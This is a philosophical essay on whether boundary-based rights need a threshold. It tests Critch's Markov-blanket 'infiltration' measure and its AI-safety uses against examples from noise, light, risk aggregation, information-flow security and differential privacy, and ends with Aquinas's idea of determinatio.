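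On Critch's measure, ordinary seeing and hearing add nothing to infiltration, since the observer already knows what her eyes and ears have received. This is nearly the reverse of Rothbard's rule, which counted whatever people can sense and required proof of harm for the rest. A floodlight that keeps the sleeper awake doesn't count if it works entirely through her eyes, nor does the church bell that gave Rogers convulsions, if it worked through his ears. A router's waves count to whatever extent they change anything inside her. The measure therefore misses most of what neighbours complain about, at any threshold.

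Critch prefers it because people and other living systems with very different values might be able to agree on it. He suggests that preferences are easier to share when people can state them in widely meaningful terms such as mutual information and causation, and he expects colonies of living systems to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries. He calls this speculation, but thinks there is a theorem to be found. In a later post, quoted in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch says he wants "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences".

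People had much the same hope for the fence, and the formula partly fulfils it. Two observers who use the same model of the world and divide it in the same way will calculate the same infiltration, whatever their views on lamps. But Critch doesn't set a numerical limit, which a rule that forbids things needs. He says that infiltration "can't be too large" if the boundary is to stay fairly intact. That is reasonable in a definition of a living system, since there is no sharp line between living and nonliving things either.

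### A lamp and a lethal leak

Suppose two influences reach a holder without passing through her perceptions. One comes from a neighbour's lamp, which is on for a random half of all days. On those days it marks a single molecule deep inside her body. The mark does nothing and she will never notice it, but it records perfectly whether the lamp was on. Before looking at the lamp, the observer has only an even chance of guessing whether there will be a new mark. After looking he is certain, so the lamp carries 1 bit a day.

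The other influence is a gas that she can't smell or feel. It leaks into her house with a probability of 0.001 on any given day, and kills her if it does. If nothing else threatens her life, the leak carries

0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0100 + 0.0014 = 0.0114 bits a day.

The lamp's infiltration is about 88 times as large as the leak's, so no threshold in bits can forbid the leak without also forbidding the lamp. Yet the leak would give her about a 31% chance of dying within a year.

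The same formula gives other awkward results when the probabilities change.

| Influence that bypasses perceptions | Chance on a given day | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mark from a lamp | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmless mark from a lamp | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Lethal leak | 0.001 | 0.0114 |
| Lethal leak | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lethal leak | 0.999 | 0.0114 |
| Lethal leak | 1 | 0 |

Mutual information measures how much an observer learns by checking the environment. An almost certain death therefore gets the same score as a very unlikely one, and a certain death gets a score of zero, because the observer learns nothing by checking for a poison he knows is coming.

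Scoring each event when it happens, instead of averaging in advance, would rank the gas leak as worse than the lamp, but only because the leak is rarer, not because it is more dangerous. The leak has a probability of 0.001 and delivers about 10 bits when it occurs, while the lamp delivers 1 bit each day. By the same score, a cosmic ray that harmlessly marks a molecule, with a chance of one in a million, would deliver about 20 bits and count as a worse intrusion than the leak.

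### What else the number depends on

The length of a time step matters a good deal for a threshold. Critch leaves it open and doesn't think it crucial, which may be right for defining a boundary. If the steps are hours instead of days, the chance of a leak in each step falls to about one in 24,000, and the infiltration per step to about 0.0007 bits. A limit of 0.001 bits per step would forbid the leak if the regulator counts by the day and permit it if she counts by the hour, though the danger to the holder is the same.

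The result also depends on how the rule combines moments. Suppose someone tosses a coin one day to decide whether to kill the holder, by a method she can't perceive. That day's infiltration is 1 bit. If the rule takes the largest daily value, the coin toss and the lamp both score 1 bit. If it averages over 50 years, the coin toss scores about 0.00005 bits and the lamp still scores 1. Taking the largest value seems better here, but it also lets a single odd moment determine the whole score.

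Someone then has to decide what belongs to P. If the lungs are part of the holder's perceptions, the gas enters through P and its infiltration is zero, but if they are part of her inside, barbecue smoke counts as infiltration too. Scott Garrabrant, another AI-safety researcher, liked Critch's post but objected to this division in the comments, because some parts of a boundary feel as if both sides control them, or neither. Critch replied that one could use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to work out which side controls each feature more. That would assign every feature entirely to one side, even an eyelid that blinks in bright light and also closes when its owner is tired, and the assignment would determine whether light that reaches the inside through the eyelid counts as infiltration.

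A commenter on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) raises the same difficulty, using viruses as an example. Cells generally let viruses in, as they do nutrients, rather than having their membranes punctured. The commenter could not say what distinguishes viruses from nutrients without referring to preferences.

The level of detail affects the measure most. Critch's states describe everything in the world, down to the last particle. The movements of the few carbon dioxide molecules from a neighbour's breath that end up in the holder's blood could easily carry more bits than the lamp and the gas combined. At this level of detail, nearly everything a neighbour does counts as infiltration, and the threat to the holder's life is hard to distinguish from the movements of molecules. Critch left simplified variables to a later post.

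At the opposite extreme, an analyst could record only whether the holder is alive. The lamp's mark then scores zero because the description omits it, while the leak still scores 0.0114. A limit of 0.001 bits a day would permit the lamp and forbid the leak, as a sensible rule should. People with very different values could probably accept that limit, since hardly anybody wants their neighbours to kill them, just as hardly anybody objects to ICNIRP's aim of preventing overheating. But the formula gives the right result only because someone first decided to include death in the description and leave out the marked molecule. An analyst who recorded whether the holder is asleep would get different results from the same formula.

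Finally, all these figures depend on an assumed probability distribution over histories of the world. If one engineer thinks the pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking and another thinks it has a 1 in 100,000 chance, their estimates of the infiltration will differ by a factor of about 60. Better evidence about pipes could settle that disagreement without anyone comparing interests. It's less clear how evidence could settle which circumstances to include. Almost any boundary looks sound in a model where every day is quiet, so someone has to decide how many fires, burglaries and epidemics to include.

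### Crossings by the holder's own rule

The parts of Critch's definition beyond infiltration may help with the lamp and the leak. He requires that a *decision rule* describe the living system fairly well. The rule is a function that takes the system's inside, actions and perceptions at one moment and gives probabilities for its inside and actions at the next. The system's decisions must also not spoil the rule's future accuracy, which means the system must keep itself going as a decision-maker.

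He uses this to explain how a crossing can be peaceful. In his example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it.

The idea works well for crossings that the holder decides about. But she doesn't perceive the lamp's mark or the gas, so she never decides whether to let them in. If a crossing is peaceful only when her own decision rule leads her to accept it, both are violations. Following the rule also isn't enough to make a crossing acceptable. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint follows his own decision rule, and in a sense a cell that admits a virus does too.

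Critch's requirement that the rule stay accurate in future is more promising. The gas ends the holder's decision-making and the mark doesn't, so we can use this requirement to rank them correctly without knowing what she wants. It applies even to gas that is certain to come and carries no information.

However, it misses serious intrusions. If a surgeon takes one of her kidneys while she sleeps, she may recover and go on seeing, choosing and acting much as before. A defender could say that the surgeon disrupted her decision rule because it didn't predict the loss of the kidney, but it didn't predict the mark on the molecule either, so the lamp would also be an intrusion. Counting only the end of her decision-making would exclude the lamp, but it would also exclude the surgeon's theft. To count the kidney and not the molecule, somebody has to say which changes inside her are important.

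Critch suggests two ways of measuring a decision rule's error, one based on information and one based on distance. That judgment would go into defining the distance. By the information measure, the smallest error any rule can achieve in a single step equals the infiltration, so the lamp still looks 88 times worse than the gas. The distance measure assumes that we can say how far apart any two states of the holder are, and it measures how far her actual states are, on average, from the predicted ones.

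Here *d* is the distance between a marked and an unmarked holder, and *D* is the distance between a living and a dead one. The average error for the lamp is 0.5*d*, because no rule can do better than guessing. For the gas, a rule that always predicts survival has an average error of 0.001*D*. So the gas scores higher than the lamp only if *D* is more than 500 times *d*.

Almost everyone would say that death is much further from a person's ordinary state than the mark is, but they would say so because death matters and the mark doesn't. A purely physical distance, such as how much matter has moved, might put a haircut further from that state than a stopped heart. Critch says that many applications have a natural distance, which is plausible for a robot's position in a room. But for a human body, a table of distances that treated the kidney, the haircut and the heart sensibly would look very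 much like WHO's disability weights.

### Can the blanket follow the person?

All of this assumes that an analyst can find the holder. The AI researcher Abram Demski doubted that a Markov blanket could identify the holder. His *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents an argument that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. In a physical model of the world, the variables describe small regions of space and time, and a blanket is a fixed set of those variables. An agent that always sits still or moves predictably fits inside one, but nearly everything that people call an agent moves in response to what happens around it.

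In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Lakin retells the argument with a grasshopper that may hop either way. A blanket that covers both landing places contains some empty air, and one that covers neither misses some of the grasshopper. Demski saw that a model could avoid this by including a variable for the agent wherever it goes, but whoever builds that model has already found the agent and doesn't need the blanket to find it.

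Demski later withdrew the argument and marked his post as no longer endorsed, after the researcher John Wentworth pointed out that a blanket needn't be a fixed set of places. It can be any variable that makes the inside and the outside independent, such as the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin happens to be. But Demski thought a question remained about how to distinguish inputs from outputs, as Critch wants to do. That requires a boundary with causes on either side of it, and if the boundary's variables have no fixed place in a causal model, it's hard to say which way an influence runs. A rule against infiltration depends on that direction. Without it, the rule may not distinguish a holder who wanders into the lamplight from a neighbour who points the lamp at her.

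In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues make a related criticism of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others who use Markov blankets to mark where an agent ends. They trace the idea to its use as a tool for statistical inference inside a model, and argue that the literature confuses this with a physical boundary in the world. I think the criticism also applies to any claim that calculating infiltration can by itself show where a person's boundary is.

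More recently, researchers have accepted that blankets leak and tried to measure how much. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, replaces the all-or-nothing blanket with a density between 0 and 1 that measures how well the inside and outside are separated at each point in space. This describes a leaky boundary better, but a rule would still need to specify what density is enough.

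In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) proposes a way to choose a level. He says every real boundary must leak, because an agent that took in nothing could not learn or cooperate. He therefore looks for blankets that leak no more than a small amount of mutual information, ε, and would choose the ε that gives the best predictions. The sleeper and the stargazer could agree on this level, since neither has to say what is bad about lamps. But the level is used to identify which variables make up an agent, and a level that is good for finding people in data need not be good for deciding what others may do to them.

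In Zarncke's simulations of simple machines, the program quickly merged agents that shared resources or interacted, and it treated separate solar panels that all responded alike to the sun as one agent. It might therefore treat a family that shared a kitchen as a single holder, and then nothing one member did to another would cross a boundary. The program also tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so it might misclassify whether a person is alive, which changes only once.

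### What its supporters want from it

Lakin at first defined boundary violations as infiltration across human Markov blankets. Taken literally, this sets the threshold at zero, and he acknowledged that airborne viruses get in whatever people do. He replied that people actively try to reduce such leaks. By 2024 he wrote that *low* infiltration indicates that nobody has pierced the boundary. In the discussion that followed, he said he no longer wanted to regard piercing as necessarily objective. He thought that someone distracted by a noise should usually become less distractible, but that society collectively agrees to blame a person who blows an airhorn in someone else's ear.

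David Dalrymple, an AI-safety researcher known as Davidad, instead wants mathematics that matches a view about harm he already holds. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue with Lakin, he says his ultimate goal is to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding people from cooperation. He wants these for a plan to keep powerful AI systems safe, and expects boundaries to cover only part of what safety requires. Because he starts from a view about harm, it is not a problem for him if the threshold depends on a judgment about harm.

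Davidad's earlier proposal shows what could go wrong if infiltration were the measure. Lakin's *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) quotes his idea of a "night watchman", an AI system that would only guarantee everybody's basic security. It would score how far each citizen's boundaries are violated and how far each falls short of basic natural resources, and judge the whole situation by the worst-off citizen's score. This needs no threshold, but it relies even more on the measure. If the watchman scored violations in bits, it would help the woman with the marked molecule before someone with the gas leak.

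Davidad later gave a fuller account in a comment under Lakin's 2024 post. The boundary belongs to a simplified model of a person, and an action pierces it if it makes that model predict worse than a version that allows for influences that bypass the boundary. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce the boundary, but a sound does if it causes damage or goes beyond the boundary's "operating conditions". By damage he means changes inside a person that the model can't describe well as mental states. Destroying someone's food supply almost surely isn't a violation, so an AI system would need separate instructions to keep people fed. Completely enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably is a violation, because people can normally walk from one street to another.

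This handles the porch light easily, since lamplight is a normal part of life. But it does so in much the same way as the test of ordinary use, with a typical person as the reference, and whoever builds the model decides which conditions are typical. A threshold set at what people are used to also permits the bad things they are used to. Davidad admits that advertising is a weak point, because "the precedented patterns in advertising are already pretty bad".

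Consent needs more work as well. Davidad notes that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour, even if the patient wanted the operation. He hopes that Critch's idea of *boundary protocols*, or agreed procedures for crossing, will solve this, but in 2024 he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. He also called the single clock that Critch's formula relies on "clearly inadequate", and would prefer to order events by which ones can cause which others.

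Under the same dialogue, a commenter asked how much of a toxin one person may feed another before violating a boundary. Carbon dioxide from breath, a little alcohol and a lot of alcohol all seem to need different answers, and he could not think of one rule that gave them all. A critic of Lakin's post described the general difficulty as a dilemma. If the boundary is narrow, people can easily find ways to torture someone without crossing it. If it is so wide that nothing outside it can hurt her, other people cross it constantly, and the theory becomes one of implied consent.

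### How computer security gave up on zero

Computer scientists have dealt with unwanted flows of information for much longer. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer (1982) defined *non-interference*. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. This definition sets the threshold for information flow at zero. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system meets it without anyone having to say how valuable the secrets are.

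But many useful programs can't satisfy strict non-interference. When a cash machine rejects a wrong four-digit PIN, it reveals that the PIN isn't the one entered. A thief who tries one of the 10,000 possible numbers learns about 0.0015 bits on average. The rule would forbid the machine to respond, so nobody could withdraw money. Researchers therefore began to measure leaks, often with mutual information.

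They then faced a problem like that of the lamp and the gas. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Geoffrey Smith (2009) compared two kinds of program that handle a secret 64-bit key. One reveals the whole key an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise, an average of about 8.2 bits. The other always reveals 9 bits and keeps the remaining 55 secret. The first program is slightly safer as measured by mutual information, but an attacker has at least a one-in-eight chance of getting the key from it and practically no chance with the other.

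Smith proposed measuring instead how much a leak improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. This is a good measure for a key, since part of a key is useless to a thief. But for someone's location or medical history, a roughly correct guess can do nearly as much damage as an exact one. Smith and other researchers later generalised the measure with a *gain function*, which assigns each guess a value to the attacker. The formula works for any secret once somebody has chosen these values, which requires a judgment about what is at stake that Critch's formula has no place for.

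*Differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about people, avoids some of these problems by limiting the worst case instead of an average. The publisher adds random noise so that any published result is almost equally likely whether or not a given person's record is in the data. Including the record can multiply the probability of a result by at most *e* to the power of a parameter called epsilon. This factor is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1 and about 2.7 when epsilon is 1. The guarantee doesn't depend on assumptions about how likely different databases are.

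A similar limit on how the environment may affect the inside of a person would also forbid the lamp. The mark appears if and only if the lamp is on, so the lamp increases the mark's probability by an infinite factor, which no finite epsilon allows. The gas increases the holder's chance of dying that day by a large but finite factor, since she might have died of something else.

Someone must also choose epsilon. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, wrote in 2008 that the choice is essentially a social question. The 2025 guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology help people evaluate claims of differential privacy, but don't prescribe one epsilon for every use.

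The US Census Bureau had to choose an epsilon for the 2020 census figures that states use to draw electoral districts. A trial version in the spring of 2021 had a total epsilon of 12.2. After data users asked for more accurate counts, the bureau raised it to 19.61 for the final version. Everyone could check what each value guaranteed, but the bureau could not use the mathematics to determine how much privacy a resident of a small town should give up for a more accurate map.

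## Do many permitted crossings add up to a forbidden one?

The Census Bureau applied its epsilon to all the redistricting figures together, because tables that each reveal almost nothing about a resident can reveal a lot when combined. Other crossings also add up. Any threshold above zero lets each person send a little across the boundary. If enough people do, the holder may suffer serious harm even though nobody has committed an intrusion.

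Sobel objects that exemptions for tiny risks allow those risks to add up. If a million people each expose the same woman to a risk just under a one-in-a-million cut-off, she has about a 63% chance of coming to harm, yet none of them has infringed her rights. The same cut-off permits one person to release a carcinogen that gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of dying.

### Ten heat pumps and one bedroom

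Suppose ten households each install a heat pump, and each pump produces 45 decibels at the same bedroom window. Ten equal and unrelated sounds carry ten times the energy of one, which adds 10 decibels, so the total at the window is 55. All ten pumps comply if the town limits each one to 50 decibels at the window, but together they break a 50-decibel limit on the total noise a bedroom may receive, with about three times the sound energy it allows. Sobel draws the same distinction for risk, between a limit on how much each person may *impose* and a limit on how much each person may *have imposed on her*.

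A stricter limit on each source only postpones the problem. If every machine produces 40 decibels at the window, it takes ten of them to reach 50. At 30 decibels it takes a hundred, and at 20 decibels a thousand. A town that knows how many machines to expect can sensibly choose a limit with some margin, but it will have to lower the limit as more people buy them.

Limiting the total noise that reaches the bedroom protects the woman however many neighbours she has, but it leaves the owners unsure whether they are intruding. Three of the machines give 49.8 decibels together, and a fourth brings the total to 51. A man who has run his heat pump for ten years may become part of an intrusion when three neighbours buy the same model, although he has done nothing new. Part of the appeal of boundary-based rules was that a stranger could see which side of the fence someone was standing on. This man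 can't tell whether he is intruding by looking at the fence, or even by measuring his own machine, because the answer also depends on what his neighbours are running.

He also has to know which sounds count towards the total. If a nearby road already produces 49 decibels at the window, one 45-decibel machine raises the total to 50.5, which is over the limit, so nobody on the street may run one. Torpman counts only effects that people cause, so on his view a waterfall as loud as the road would not count. This makes sense if the rule concerns what people do to each other, but the waterfall would disturb the woman's sleep as much as the road does.

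Someone then has to share out the permitted total. The town could let the first three owners keep their machines and forbid the rest, much as Rothbard's rule of prior use would. Or it could give all ten an equal share, limiting each machine to 40 decibels. The sleeper and the stargazer could agree on either scheme without comparing harms, so sharing out the total doesn't necessarily involve a hidden judgment about harm. But prior use leaves newcomers with nothing, and equal shares require the town to choose whether to divide the total by machine, household or person. An owner who is seldom at home would also hold a share he hardly uses, while a family with a sick baby needs a bigger pump. If the town gives the family more for that reason, it is ranking interests again, much as Mulkeen did when she excused whatever a normal life requires.

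### A cap at the receiver

American radio regulators once proposed a limit of this kind. They had traditionally fixed the power of each transmitter, but the FCC's *Establishment of an Interference Temperature Metric to Quantify and Manage Interference* (2003) opened a proceeding on a different approach. CommLawBlog's *FCC Abandons Interference Temperature Idea* (2007) explains that transmitters would have varied their power to limit the energy at "victim receivers, where interference actually occurs".

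The plan was meant to let unlicensed devices operate in bands that licence holders already used. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the FCC wanted to measure the gap between existing background noise and the level at which a licensed service would need protection, and let other devices share that gap. Gregson reports in *FCC warming to interference-temperature concept, will proceed cautiously* that the commission chose the 6 and 12 gigahertz bands for a trial, and that its chief engineer said the first rule was "to do no harm".

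Nearly every licensee objected that the plan put its service at risk. The FCC abandoned the plan in May 2007, explaining in its official summary that nobody had supplied specific technical rules for carrying it out and that the evidence it had collected was out of date (FCC, 2007). According to the order, as quoted in Radio World, commenters generally thought the approach was "not a workable concept" and would increase interference.

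A cap at the receiver might still work. The FCC expressly left the merits open, and the licensees had an obvious interest in keeping newcomers out. But the practical difficulty is much like the heat-pump owner's. To set a device's power correctly, its designer needs a way to estimate how much energy other devices are already sending to a receiver that may be out of sight, and that amount changes whenever someone nearby switches something on. A fixed limit on the device's own power doesn't require this estimate.

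### Adding up over a billion people

Even a workable cap on what each holder receives would not forbid releasing the carcinogen. If the cap is a one-in-a-million risk of death, the release exposes each of the billion people to only a thousandth of the permitted risk, but on average one of them dies. To forbid the release, the rule must also limit the total risk that one source imposes on everybody.

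In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) defends this kind of adding up. He imagines engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a reactor component will fail catastrophically on a given day. If there are ten reactors with a thousand such components each, the engineers take that chance a million times in a hundred days. Parfit concludes that a tiny chance matters when it affects very many people or when people take it very many times, because the large number roughly cancels out how small the chance is. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers use to estimate such dangers, deals with tiny effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's account does.

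Adding up crossings over many people is harder to justify within a boundary-based theory than adding up crossings from many sources. The ten heat pumps keep one woman awake, and she can complain about all the noise. But before anyone falls ill, none of the billion people can complain of more than a one-in-a-billion risk. In a passage that Torpman quotes, Nozick based rights on the fact that people lead separate lives, so no one may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. A defender of the theory who combines a billion people's risks to forbid the carcinogen has to explain why a surgeon may not combine five patients' gains to justify taking one person's organs.

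He could answer that anyone the carcinogen kills has suffered a very serious crossing, even though nobody knew in advance who it would be. That seems right, but it is equally true of anyone a falling plane kills, so it gives no reason to exempt tiny risks.

If a rule limits a source's total effect, whether the source is permitted also depends on how many people live nearby. The porch light that 31,000 people might see would be a larger intrusion than the same light in a desert, and the intrusion would grow as more people moved in.

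### Contributions that nobody notices

If one of the ten owners switches off his heat pump, the noise level at the window falls from 55 decibels to about 54.5. The woman in bed probably won't notice the change, and each owner can truthfully tell her this about his own pump.

Parfit describes a case with many sources and many holders. A thousand torturers once had one victim each, and each torturer turned a switch a thousand times, causing severe pain in steps too small to notice. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. A rule that exempted unnoticeable crossings would permit every press of the button.

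Parfit considers two explanations of why the torturers still act wrongly. If pain can get worse without the victim noticing, each torturer causes a thousand tiny increases, which add up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person. If it can't, each acts wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group that together causes severe pain. To separate the explanations, Parfit imagines that only one torturer presses his button, once, on a day when natural causes have already given the victims as much pain as 500 turns of the switch. Parfit was inclined to think that this man acts wrongly too, but he knew that many people disagreed, so he preferred to rely on what the group does. Parfit (1988) later withdrew this appeal to the group, writing in *What We Together Do* that "we never need to appeal to" the joint effects of people's acts.

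In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that the most puzzling cases can't arise. He imagines thousands of factories with smokestacks so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of toxin from any one factory. Perhaps a person falls ill only when the number of molecules in her body reaches some threshold, and one molecule then triggers the illness. Each owner has a small chance of causing a large harm, and Kagan thinks this is reason enough to stop polluting. He compares it to buying a chicken from a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. A customer has a one-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, which is one chicken on average.

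In other cases no single contribution seems to trigger anything. Kagan replies that we should ask the torture victim at each setting of the machine whether he is in pain. He answers no at setting 0 and yes at setting 1,000, so somewhere in between his answer must change, or at least become less confident. At that point one turn of the switch has changed how he feels, even if he couldn't detect the change by comparing the two settings directly. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach untenable, for reasons Julia Nefsky gave in a reply to him. A common worry is that people's reports of their own pain may not be reliable enough to support the argument.

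*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) gives an argument that doesn't rely on such reports. Suppose a fair lottery picks a setting from 0 to 999, and a torturer can either leave the machine there or turn it up by one. If no setting is worse than the one just below it, turning the machine up won't make the victim worse off whichever number comes up, so it seems permissible. But leaving the machine alone gives the victim equal chances of settings 0 to 999, while turning it up gives him equal chances of settings 1 to 1,000. The only difference is that turning it up replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible discomfort, which is plainly worse for him. So either some single step does make the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even though it is guaranteed to leave him no worse off. In either case, the fact that nobody would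 notice is not a sufficient defence for the heat-pump owner.

A boundary-based rule with a zero threshold doesn't need any of these arguments. Torpman responds to Zwolinski's complaint that a theory of individual rights should be able to address tiny contributions to a large problem by arguing that it can, because a person's emissions cross other people's boundaries even if they do no harm by themselves. Likewise, each torturer sends current through the victims' bodies without their consent, and so intrudes whether or not the pain gets worse. But everyone with a porch light intrudes for the same reason. A defender who exempts small crossings to permit the light loses this simple objection to the torturers. Mack's distinction between intended crossings and side effects would restore the objection to the torturers, who intend to send the current, but would not supply one to the owners of the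 heat pumps, whose noise is a side effect.

### Who has to stop?

Suppose the town gives each owner an equal share, and one of them spends a good deal of money on a 40-decibel machine while the other nine ignore the rule. The level at the window falls by about 0.3 decibels, and the woman still can't sleep.

One might say that he owes it to the others to do his part, but Nefsky argues in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that this appeal to fairness can't work until someone shows how a single act helps. Philosopher Garrett Cullity's version of the view is that it is unfair to leave other people to carry out an obligation that the whole group shares. Nefsky objects that this gives nobody a reason to go first, because until others start, no one is taking advantage of them. She also doubts that an act which makes no difference can be a share of the work. In her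 example, a group has to push a car uphill, and one member is as weak as a two-year-old. His pushing wouldn't move the car any faster or make the job easier for anyone else, so it's odd to say that fairness requires it. Nefsky still thinks that people have reasons to act in cases like the torturers'.

An exact noise limit at the window partly answers this objection. If the owners switch off their 45-decibel machines one at a time, the seventh brings the total under 50 decibels. An owner who doesn't know how many others will switch off may therefore have some chance of deciding whether the street complies, like the customer who may trigger the butcher's order. But even if his act decides this, the woman might not hear any difference.

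A court could instead hold each owner responsible for the whole noise, so that the woman could sue any of the ten without proving which machine kept her awake. This would prevent a million polluters from carrying on just because nobody can trace an injury to any one of them. But the court has to decide who belongs to the group. Nefsky discusses Christopher Kutz's proposal that people are accountable for what they intentionally do as part of a joint project. The ten owners have no joint project, since each just wants a warm house.

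If the court goes by physical contribution instead, it must also count an eleventh neighbour whose wind chime reaches the window at 20 decibels and adds about a thousandth of a decibel to the total. Making him pay for the heat pumps would be absurd, so the court will want to exempt contributions that small. But that exemption is another threshold for each source, and a thousand such wind chimes would together produce 50 decibels.

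## Must the rule state an exact level, and who may set it?

An exemption for wind chimes would need its own threshold, as would most other repairs to boundary-based rules, but critics may be wrong to demand an exact number. People agree that some men are bald and others aren't, although nobody can say how many hairs make the difference, and nobody concludes that baldness is a confused idea.

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan defends self-ownership in this way. Flanigan (2020), in *Boundary Problems and Self-Ownership*, sets out the critics' argument in steps, which come roughly to this:

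1. Self-ownership theory relies on vague moral concepts.
2. A theory that relies on a vague moral concept must say exactly where the concept stops applying.
3. Every exact version of self-ownership permits too much or forbids too much.
4. A theory that gives such implausible results, even at the margin, is mistaken.
5. So self-ownership theory is mistaken.

Flanigan denies steps 2, 3 and 4.

### From the lamp to the laser

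Suppose a man starts with a 3-watt porch light and doubles its power every night. After about 44 doublings, it would be as bright on a door 100 metres away as Friedman's laser. Everyone agrees that the light doesn't violate his neighbour's rights on the first night and does on the last, but nobody can name the night on which the violation began. Huemer inferred that there must be some amount of light at which it begins. Flanigan thinks a theory of rights doesn't have to specify an exact amount, any more than a theory of cruelty has to specify how many unkind remarks make a person cruel.

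This seems right about moral theories in general, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide now whether an act is allowed. After eight doublings, the light at a window 100 metres away would be a little under 2 lux, several times the light of a full moon. If the neighbour sues, the judge has to order the man to turn the lamp down or let him keep it on, even if the case is borderline.

She could always permit doubtful cases, which in effect sets the threshold where light becomes clearly excessive, or always forbid them, which sets it where light stops being clearly harmless. To choose between these policies, she must decide whether doubt should count against the lamp's owner or his neighbour. The owner can avoid the problem by keeping his lamp dim, but then he gives up light he may have been entitled to use.

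Nozick assumed for simplicity that people can work out what their rights are. Sobel suggests that this assumption may make sense if the debate is about what makes an act an infringement, rather than about a procedure that people could actually follow. Flanigan's point about vagueness is strong if the debate is about the first question. But one of the main attractions of a boundary-based rule was that it seemed easy to check, and checking requires a procedure.

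Vagueness also explains only part of the disagreement about lamps. *Tall* is vague, but everyone who uses the word is talking about height. The sleeper and the stargazer disagree even about what to measure. Neither regards a lamp that lights only the sky as a borderline case, so telling them that the concept is vague won't settle their disagreement.

### Odd results

Flanigan also denies that odd results at the margin refute a theory. Age laws produce such results all the time. For example, a person may vote on her eighteenth birthday but not the day before, when she was hardly less wise. The jump in wrongness that Sobel finds at any cut-off for risk may be an oddity of the same kind, which people can accept for the sake of having a cut-off. But this defence doesn't help the zero threshold, because a theory that forbids breathing and lighting a lamp is wrong about ordinary life, not just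 at the margin.

Her remaining claim is that critics haven't shown that every precise version fails. Sobel's own paper partly supports her. He says he can't examine all sixteen versions allowed by the four exceptions that Vallentyne and colleagues propose, and he argues only that no exception looks adequate on its own. Some might still work in combination, especially with Mack's distinction between intended crossings and side effects. The table shows which acts would be exempt under three combinations.

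| Act | Harm is trivial *or* very unlikely | Harm is trivial *and* very unlikely | Crossing is a side effect, and harm is trivial or very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting a porch | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Flying over a house | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Stealing a pin | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Taking organs by lottery | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Pulling the trigger of a million-chamber revolver for fun | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |

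The version in the last column gives the answers most people would want except in the revolver case, because the man who pulls the trigger needn't intend to hit anyone. One bad result in five is much better than forbidding all lamps, and Flanigan could reasonably say that it doesn't refute the theory. Anyone who adopts this version still has to decide which harms are trivial, so her defence may show that self-ownership isn't absurd but not that people can apply it without judging harm.

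### A choice within a range

Even if morality doesn't set an exact level, it might set a range and let people choose a point within it. In *Whether every human law is derived from the natural law?*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas describes how this could work. He says that human laws come in two ways from natural law, the moral requirements that people can discover by reason. Some are conclusions, as "one must not kill" follows from the principle that one should do harm to no man. Others make a general requirement specific, much as a builder gives the idea of a house a particular shape. For example, natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished, but lawmakers choose the punishment. The Latin name for such a choice is *determinatio*.

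The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* updates the example to an architect designing a maternity hospital for a town. She could design most of it differently, but its doors have to be more than two feet high. Similarly, morality might require that people be able to sleep at home, but leave a town free to limit the light at bedroom windows to 0.5, 1 or 2 lux. On this view, it isn't a flaw in moral principles that they can't determine the exact height at which a homeowner's claim against aircraft ends.

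A limit can create a real obligation even if the number could have been different. The general principle is that people ought to be able to sleep, and the town has chosen a limit of 1 lux to secure that, so residents ought to keep to it. Before the town set the limit, a resident whose lamp cast 1.5 lux on someone's window may have wronged nobody. Now that resident does wrong someone, although the same lamp is still acceptable in the next town, where the limit is 2 lux. Aquinas held that such a choice has only the force of human law, and he attributed differences between peoples' laws to the great variety of human affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the obligation is presumptive, so people may disregard a limit if it is seriously unjust.

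The standard example of a *determinatio* is the side of the road on which people drive. Nobody has to rank harms to choose the left, because both sides are equally safe as long as everyone uses the same one. Limits on light are slightly different, since a lamp's owner would prefer 2 lux and his neighbour 0.5. But if both accept that every level between those figures is tolerable, they can toss a coin or take the nearest round number. The sleeper and the stargazer could then agree on the level without comparing their interests, as the test for a hidden harm judgment requires.

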